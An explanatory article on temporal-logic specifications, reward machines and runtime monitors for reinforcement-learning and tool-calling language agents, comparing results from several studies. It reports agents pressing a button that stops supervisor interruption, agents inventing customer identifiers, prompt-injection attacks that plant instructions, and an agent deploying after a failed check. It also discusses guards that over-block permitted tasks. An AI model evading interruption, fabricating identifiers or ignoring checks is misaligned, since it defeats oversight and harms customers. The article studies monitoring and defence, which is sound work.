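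In a taxi task, the formula required the agent to visit a maintenance location if it received a maintenance warning. Every learned policy avoided the situation that triggers the warning, including those trained without the formula. This may be what a designer wants, since avoiding a fault is usually better than repairing it. The FrozenLake and taxi formulas also required the agent to finish its main task, so neither experiment produced an agent that satisfied its formula by doing nothing.

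Another of Bacchiani's experiments supports the case for formal specifications. In a safety test designed by DeepMind, an agent can press a button that stops its supervisor from interrupting it. Of 50 policies trained on the task reward alone, 47 pressed the button, while none did when trained on a formula that included G ¬button_pressed. The formula prevented this exploit because its author knew about it in advance.

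To find out whether a rule influenced training, an engineer might delete it from the formula, retrain and compare the policies. Bacchiani proves that this test can mislead. A policy that always satisfies the full formula also satisfies the shorter one, so it is optimal for both. Any difference between the trained policies may therefore be an accident of learning. Training did produce clearly different policies when one formula required a visit to "act" and the other forbade it.

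### Specifications too coarse to learn from

A formula can match its author's intent exactly and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose a robot must reach zone A and then zone B, but part of A lies behind a one-way gate, and a robot that enters that part can't get out. A reward for reaching A is the same in both parts, so the robot may learn to enter the part it can't leave.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, call such specifications coarse and present AutoSpec, a program that refines them. It works with SpectRL, a language that builds tasks from goals to achieve, conditions to maintain, sequences and alternatives. Each specification becomes a graph whose edges are short tasks of the form "get from this region to that one while staying in the safe area". When the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec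 tries four changes in turn and keeps the first that brings success above a set threshold:

- SeqRefine cuts the target region down to the part that successful runs reached, and removes places where runs failed from the safe area.
- AddRefine inserts a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
- PastRefine narrows the edge's starting region to the part from which runs succeeded.
- OrRefine adds a detour through another region in the graph.

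Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. Refinement therefore can't relax the task or raise the best achievable satisfaction probability, so any gain has to come from making a good policy easier to find.

They tested the refinements on room-navigation tasks, each designed to contain one particular fault:

| Fault | Refinement | Success before | Success after |
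|---|---|---|---|
| Goal region contains a trap | SeqRefine | 15% | 85% |
| Shortest path is dangerous | SeqRefine | 30% | 75% |
| Route is too long to learn | AddRefine | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points are hopeless | PastRefine | 40% | 80% |

Narrowing an intermediate region is useful because the robot can aim for the better part of it. But a robot can't choose where a run begins, so some of the gain in the last result may come from no longer counting runs with hopeless starts.

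In randomly generated environments with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%, and average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. These results are for DiRL, a learning algorithm that explores one edge thoroughly before moving on. LSTS spreads its effort over all the edges, and with it some edges had none of the successful runs that AutoSpec needs.

The guarantee does not help if the original formula is wrong. G ¬pick ("never pick up a parcel") implies the delivery rule, G(pick → F deliver), so it is a valid refinement of that rule by the paper's definition. SpectRL avoids this case because each of its specifications includes something to achieve.

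### From English to formulas

People who can't write temporal logic can ask a language model to translate their requirements into it. The resulting formula may be well-formed, which means a program can parse it, but still not say what they intended.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) report some of the best recent results in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They gave six models 15 requirements from software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. They found only two syntax errors, but the share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

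In 23 cases, the formula could be true when the requirement was violated. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that automatic control is active, e and h are the special conditions, and p means that the override is permitted. If e is true, the left side is false, so the formula holds whether or not the override is permitted. It never enforces the exception. The six models translated this requirement correctly in only 17% of attempts.

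Quansah and Bonnah (2026) ran a larger and stricter test in *NeuroNL2LTL*. Their system, based on a three-billion-parameter model, translates English into a restricted form of English that a program converts to LTL. A checker then looks for formulas that are always false or always true. The test covered 13 technical fields, and a translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. Of the system's outputs, 93.7% were well-formed but only 27.8% were correct. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older general-purpose model given five examples in its prompt, the figures were 79.8% and 15.4%.

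The checks caught 28.4% of the errors. The other 71.6% were formulas with the wrong meaning that some runs satisfy and others violate, as should be true of a real requirement. (The system's overall pass rate implies a higher figure, about 81%.) In a sample of these errors, the most common was misplaced grouping, such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r).

Several differences could explain the gap between 83% and 27.8%. Quansah and Bonnah used more deeply nested formulas and smaller or older models. They also compared each output with a single reference, which can count a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence as wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted alternatives.

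Forcing a model to follow the grammar improves syntax more than meaning. With the tools in *LTLGuard* (2026), the share of well-formed formulas from the small model Mistral-7B rose from 10% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% were correct. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that existing systems translated the logical structure accurately but struggled to connect the propositions to a particular environment, which a robot needs before it can label anything.

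A similar gap appears in other formal languages. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested models on TLA+, a language for describing software systems. All 26 of GPT-5's specifications were well-formed, but only seven passed a model checker. Some failures in the study came from configuration problems rather than wrong logic, and passing doesn't prove that a specification matches its English description.

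*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls specification the bottleneck and reports that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL are correct. PDDL describes a starting situation and a goal. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4o scored 24.8% without examples and a version of Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained for the task scored 34.2%. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but most of them did not match the problem described in the text.

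The range is a poor estimate of how well current models translate temporal logic. The tested models are from 2024, and many of their errors came from adding object types that the given planning domain did not use. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well make fewer mistakes.

### Reward machines written by a language model

ARM-FM generates a reward machine directly from a task description. Given the description in English and an image of the environment, GPT-4o writes the machine, the Python code for its labels, and a short instruction for each machine state. A second model, or a person, criticises the draft over several rounds. The policy receives the current instruction as a list of numbers. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" produce similar lists, so the policy can reuse what it learned from one for the other.

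Creus Castanver and colleagues trained agents on grid worlds with keys and doors, a Minecraft-like world and a simulated robot arm. With the generated machines, an agent solved three long grid tasks on which the baselines made no progress. In the Minecraft-like world, another agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. Without further training, one policy also solved a new task made up of familiar subtasks. Each experiment used three random seeds. The standard learning baselines had no rewards for intermediate stages, so the results show that the generated stages are useful, but not whether they are as good as an expert's.

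People had to correct some of the machines. One had no transition for the agent dropping a key after picking it up, and GPT-4o added it when a person pointed this out. Another gave too few intermediate rewards. On the robot-arm tasks, the reward values led agents to, for example, grasp an object without moving it to its target. A person changed the values but kept the events that triggered them.

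Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their intermediate rewards preserve the best policy if no cycle earns a positive total and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can earn without finishing. These conditions are not enough when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for collecting a parcel and 1 for delivering it. A route that always collects the parcel but delivers it only 80% of the time earns 1.3 on average. A route that collects it 85% of the time and then always delivers it earns 1.275, so the route with fewer deliveries gets the higher reward.

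Open-weight models wrote 1,000 machines for another set of grid tasks, and nobody corrected any of them. A separate language model judged the machines and rated those from larger models as correct more often. If the judge misread a task in the same way as the model that wrote the machine, it would approve the mistake. A careful human reader could notice that a machine has no transition for a dropped key, but would find it much harder to tell from the reward values that an arm will learn to grasp an object and stop there.

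## Do temporal rules work for language agents?

A customer-service language agent acts by calling tools, such as "look up order" or "issue refund", that its operator has connected to a database. Each call adds one log entry with a name, arguments and a result, so the trace is already discrete and a monitor needs no sampling rate. The labels are usually reliable too. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) replayed 5,435 recorded runs that broke a rule. Correcting the most influential label raised the share of violations their monitor caught only from 75.1% to 75.4%, and most of the misses came from gaps in the rules.

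A log shows which call the agent made, but not always what the call accomplished. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share identifying details. The agent called the identity lookup with the name John Doe and the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted them. A labelling function that treats a successful lookup as "the customer was authenticated" would have been wrong.

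### From a sentence to a blocked call

Take the rule "no refund before identity is confirmed". Let r be true of a call that issues a refund, and c of a call that confirms the customer's identity. In LTL on finite traces the rule is

(¬r U c) ∨ G ¬r

The agent must either issue no refund until it has confirmed an identity, or issue none at all. Without the second option, a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours would violate the rule, because U requires c, the identity confirmation, to happen eventually.

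The automaton has three states: unconfirmed, confirmed and violated. It starts in "unconfirmed". A confirmation moves it permanently to "confirmed", and a refund before any confirmation moves it permanently to "violated". The automaton encodes a safety formula, so a monitor can enforce it by checking each call before the tool runs.

Suppose the agent looks up an order and then proposes a refund. The refund would put the automaton in "violated", so the monitor rejects the call before any money moves. The monitor leaves the rejected call out of the trace, which keeps the automaton in "unconfirmed", and reports what is missing to the agent. The agent then asks for an email address and calls the identity lookup. The monitor can't evaluate c until the result arrives, because the lookup might not find a matching user. If the lookup succeeds, the second refund attempt goes through.

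The rule still doesn't require the confirmed identity to match the order's owner, so a customer could confirm their own identity and then obtain a refund on somebody else's order. To prevent this, the rule must compare values from different calls.

### Checking calls as the model writes them

Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, makes such comparisons part of the rule. Its language has predicates such as Before and After, which translate into first-order logic. The stricter refund rule becomes

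∀t (refund at t → ∃t′ < t (lookup at t′ ∧ output(t′) = owner(order at t)))

The owner comes from a read-only query of the shop's database. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Agent-C leaves future calls unspecified, so the solver looks for any continuation that satisfies the rules. If there is none, Agent-C discards the call.

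With an open-weight model, Agent-C can intervene partway through a call. The model generates the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C regenerates only that argument. If the finished call breaks a rule, Agent-C restarts from the tool's name. Commercial models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C must prompt them for a whole new call. After a set number of failures, it inserts a harmless error call to show the model what went wrong.

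Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant, and that a session that ends normally satisfies all the rules. The guarantee is weaker for rules about the future, such as "whenever the agent opens a file, it later closes it". Agent-C never blocks a call for leaving the file open, because a later call could always close it. If the model stops before closing the file, the session ends in an error state, which the theorem doesn't cover.

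The Agent-C evaluation used τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The baselines were AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written trigger rules, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether the agent follows a written policy. In the table, "conformed" is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and "both" is the share in which it broke no rule and completed the task.

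| Agent and guard | Retail: conformed | Retail: both | Airline: conformed | Airline: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
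| GPT-5, no guard | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |

They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer pushes for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard carried out the harmful request in five of the 17 retail tasks. No agent did so when guarded by Agent-C.

The 100% conformance follows largely from the design, since Agent-C blocks every call that would break its encoding of the policy. The share of tasks completed within the rules is more informative, and it rose for all five models tested, in both domains. The gain was large for the open-weight models and small for the commercial ones, which already followed most rules on ordinary tasks. Agent-C also made tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard.

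The guarantee also depends on what the trace records. Some policies require the customer's explicit approval, which appears in the conversation but not among the tool calls. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record the approval. A rule can require that call before a refund, but the call doesn't prove that the customer approved.

### One solver query per rule

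Some monitors judge only what has already happened. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agent "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that vendors publish for agents to use. VIGIL turns each call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. Its rules take one of six main forms, such as "never", "only after" and "must be followed by". A variable can tie two events to the same value, so the refund rule can require an earlier confirmation of the same customer.

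On a finished stretch of log, such a rule becomes a finite formula. If the fourth call refunds customer 17, the formula requires call 1, 2 or 3 to have successfully confirmed customer 17. VIGIL gives Z3 this requirement and the complete record of the run. If they contradict each other, the agent has broken the rule, and the solver returns the smallest set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the fourth call as the one to block. Each rule takes one query. Since every fact is fixed, a simple loop through the log could get the same result, so the solver mainly makes it easier to handle many kinds of rule and locate the fault.

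A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafts the rules from the skill's documentation but plays no part in deciding whether a run violates them. Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled, 72 with a violation and 80 without. They compared it with AgentSpec, Progent (which allows or forbids individual calls) and a language model that judged the whole run.

| Monitor | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
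|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage over the judge came from violations that span several calls. The two performed almost equally well on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the text an agent reads, where most violations are visible in a single call. The content of events mattered as much as their order. When Li and colleagues removed the arguments from the events, the share of violations caught fell from 96% to 64%.

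The solver took 0.27 seconds per run, while drafting the rules took about four seconds and could be done once per skill. On 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one violation, an agent deployed software after a failed version check that should have stopped it. These tests measured detection on recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent would have finished its task after being blocked.

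### Contracts that separate the agent's duties from its environment's

Each of Xiao and colleagues' contracts has two formulas. The assumption specifies what the environment must provide, such as valid refund limits from a policy service. The guarantee specifies what the agent must do if the assumption holds, such as keeping refunds within those limits. If the service returns invalid limits, the contract assigns the fault to the service. Each formula corresponds to an automaton that the monitor updates after every event, and counters handle rules such as "at most two transfers".

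A contract can also require future actions. If a confirmation message must immediately follow a refund, the monitor notifies the agent and rejects any other next action. If the message only has to come eventually, no call can break the rule, so the monitor sends a reminder at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send the message.

The main test used SOPBench, which has customer-service procedures from seven domains, including banking and healthcare. The tasks include both requests that the procedure permits and requests that it forbids. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted 40 tasks per domain.

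| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

When prompting or the second model stopped forbidden tasks, the agent usually completed fewer permitted ones too. This problem grew with the length of the procedure. For procedures with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent with contracts completed all of them. With a weaker Gemini model, prompting stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, but the contracts still stopped 98%. The contracts added a median of 0.135 seconds per task.

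SOPBench is a favourable setting because it supplies each procedure as an explicit structure of constraints, which Xiao and colleagues compiled into the contracts. A company with only a written policy would first have to translate it into formulas, which can introduce the errors discussed earlier.

### Training on formal feedback

A monitor leaves the model unchanged, so the model may keep generating the same forbidden calls. Formulas can instead supply the training signal. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), Yunhao Yang and colleagues had a language model write plans for driving tasks. A program turned each plan into an automaton and checked it against temporal-logic rules. Plans that satisfied more rules ranked higher, and fine-tuning on these rankings raised the share of rules satisfied from 60% to 90%.

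This needs no human raters, but ranking plans by number of rules ignores how important each rule is, so a plan that breaks only the rule about pedestrians ranks above one that breaks two minor rules. A car that never moves can also rank well, like the idle delivery robot.

Later work has moved from ranking written plans to ranking behaviour, as Logic-VLA did with pairs of drone flights. For agents that call tools, Dantas and colleagues describe a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning in a sandbox, with rewards that depend on whether an action is benign, malicious or sensitive. These rewards don't come from a temporal formula. Xiao and colleagues leave that missing step, which is to compile contracts into reward machines for training, to future work.

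### Blocked actions and finished tasks

The best-known evidence against blocking comes from Sah and colleagues, who used the same 165 τ-bench tasks as Kamath and colleagues. A verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely.

One language model played three roles under different prompts: a planner, an actor that proposed calls, and a verifier that compared those calls with the policy. The verifier was therefore not a formal monitor. After a rejection, the actor could try again up to three times in a turn. If the verifier rejected the last attempt too, the call went through anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of episodes. The models were GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, both small. The table compares agents without a verifier to agents with the policy verifier.

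| Model and domain | Completed: without | Completed: with | Completed safely: without | Completed safely: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier, and the verifier didn't lower it in any row. The main cause of the low completion rates was invented identifiers, as in the John Doe case. An audit of the logs found them in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

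That figure is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stops 94% of violations. To let invented identifiers through in so many episodes while blocking 94% of them, the verifier would have needed well over 4,000 rejections in the retail runs that used only the policy verifier. The whole study had about 2,400 streaks of consecutive rejections, and over 95% of those were single rejections. The 94% must therefore leave out most of the invented identifiers, whereas the safe completion rate counts all the violations in the audit.

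In their systematic review, Dantas and colleagues explain the result differently, writing that agents invent identifiers to get around a blocked path. They list the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe completion rate). The data don't support either statement. The agent in the John Doe episode had no verifier, so there was no block to get around. The review also uses "verifier tax" for the gap between blocking and safe completion, whereas Sah and colleagues use it for the extra computation (1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens).

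Agents still recovered badly from rejection. Sah and colleagues report that in nearly 85% of interventions the actor found no safe alternative. When an actor used up all three attempts, the verifier had given the same reason each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped. In one airline task, however, the verifier rejected a booking change because the agent had not checked the customer's identity, and the agent then asked for the details and finished the task safely. Dantas and colleagues suggest, though nobody has tested it, that rejections are rare in training data, so one rejection puts the model in an unfamiliar situation where its errors compound.

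The results of Agent-C and the τ-bench study look contradictory, since one reports 36 to 80% safe completion in the table above and the other less than 5% on the same tasks. But the two percentages measure different things:

- Agent-C's score counts violations of the rules its developers encoded. The rule they print for looking up an order accepts any email address that belongs to the order's owner, and doesn't ask where the agent got it. The audit counts every invented identifier as a violation.
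- Agent-C's customer was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other study used Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. A customer who won't give an email address can make safe completion impossible.
- The agents differed as well. Even without a guard, Qwen3-8B completed 11% of retail tasks within Agent-C's rules.

The choice of rules alone can greatly change such a score. Xiao and colleagues scored recorded runs of Claude 3.7 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and counted a task only if the agent completed it in all four attempts without breaking a rule. The score was 0% in all three domains. Almost every successful run had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the scores were 59%, 26% and 19%.

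The studies mostly agree that blocking does not prevent agents from finishing their work. Overall completion barely changed in three of the four rows above and fell by about three points in the other, within the margin of error. It also held up under the contracts, and safe completion rose with Agent-C. The most useful next experiment would be to run the audit for invented identifiers on Agent-C's logs.

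### How the systematic review grades the evidence

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High to Very Low, to rate nine claims from 38 studies. Very Low means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They gave this grade to seven claims, including 100% conformance through runtime enforcement in closed domains and the finding that agents complete few tasks safely despite blocking. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. VIGIL and the contracts are not among the 38 studies.

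The grade is justified for the low safe completion rate, which comes from two small models and one benchmark. It needs a qualification for conformance, because a proof guarantees Agent-C's 100% if the encoded rules and the log are correct. The uncertainty is whether they are correct, and how many tasks agents would complete in other settings.

The review also supports the 100% claim with tests of AgentSpec by its own developers, and records no inconsistency between studies. But when Kamath and colleagues tested AgentSpec, it conformed in only 65 to 86% of ordinary τ-bench tasks. They wrote its rules themselves, and it was competing with their own system, so this result may understate what AgentSpec can do. It still shows that a 100% result does not necessarily carry over to a new domain.

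### Conduct that event order does not capture

Temporal rules could detect invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues propose checking that every identifier in a call appeared earlier in the session, which is an ordering rule about values. The check would have to include the customer's messages, and it could fail when the agent reformats a value.

Other behavior produces no distinctive event for a rule to detect. In the AgentDojo recordings, contracts cut the success rate of planted instructions from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. In 82% of the attacks they missed, the agent made no malicious call because the planted text only distracted it or changed its reply. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

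The log that a monitor checks doesn't record every event. VIGIL missed a case in which a script wrote an archive without encryption and deleted the original, because the log recorded only that the agent had run the script. Other rules depend on a judgement about scale or purpose. One skill restricted "bulk" calendar changes, but the formula left out that word, so VIGIL raised an alarm over a single rescheduled meeting. A formula can set a limit, such as ten changes, but someone has to choose the number.

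Honesty is even harder to check. Suppose two agents confirm a customer's identity, obtain approval and issue the same refund, but one of them falsely tells the customer that accepting it waives the right to complain. Their tool calls are identical, so every formula over those calls has the same truth value for both. A designer could add the proposition "the reply is truthful", but a classifier would have to decide when it is true, and its mistakes would carry over to the monitor.
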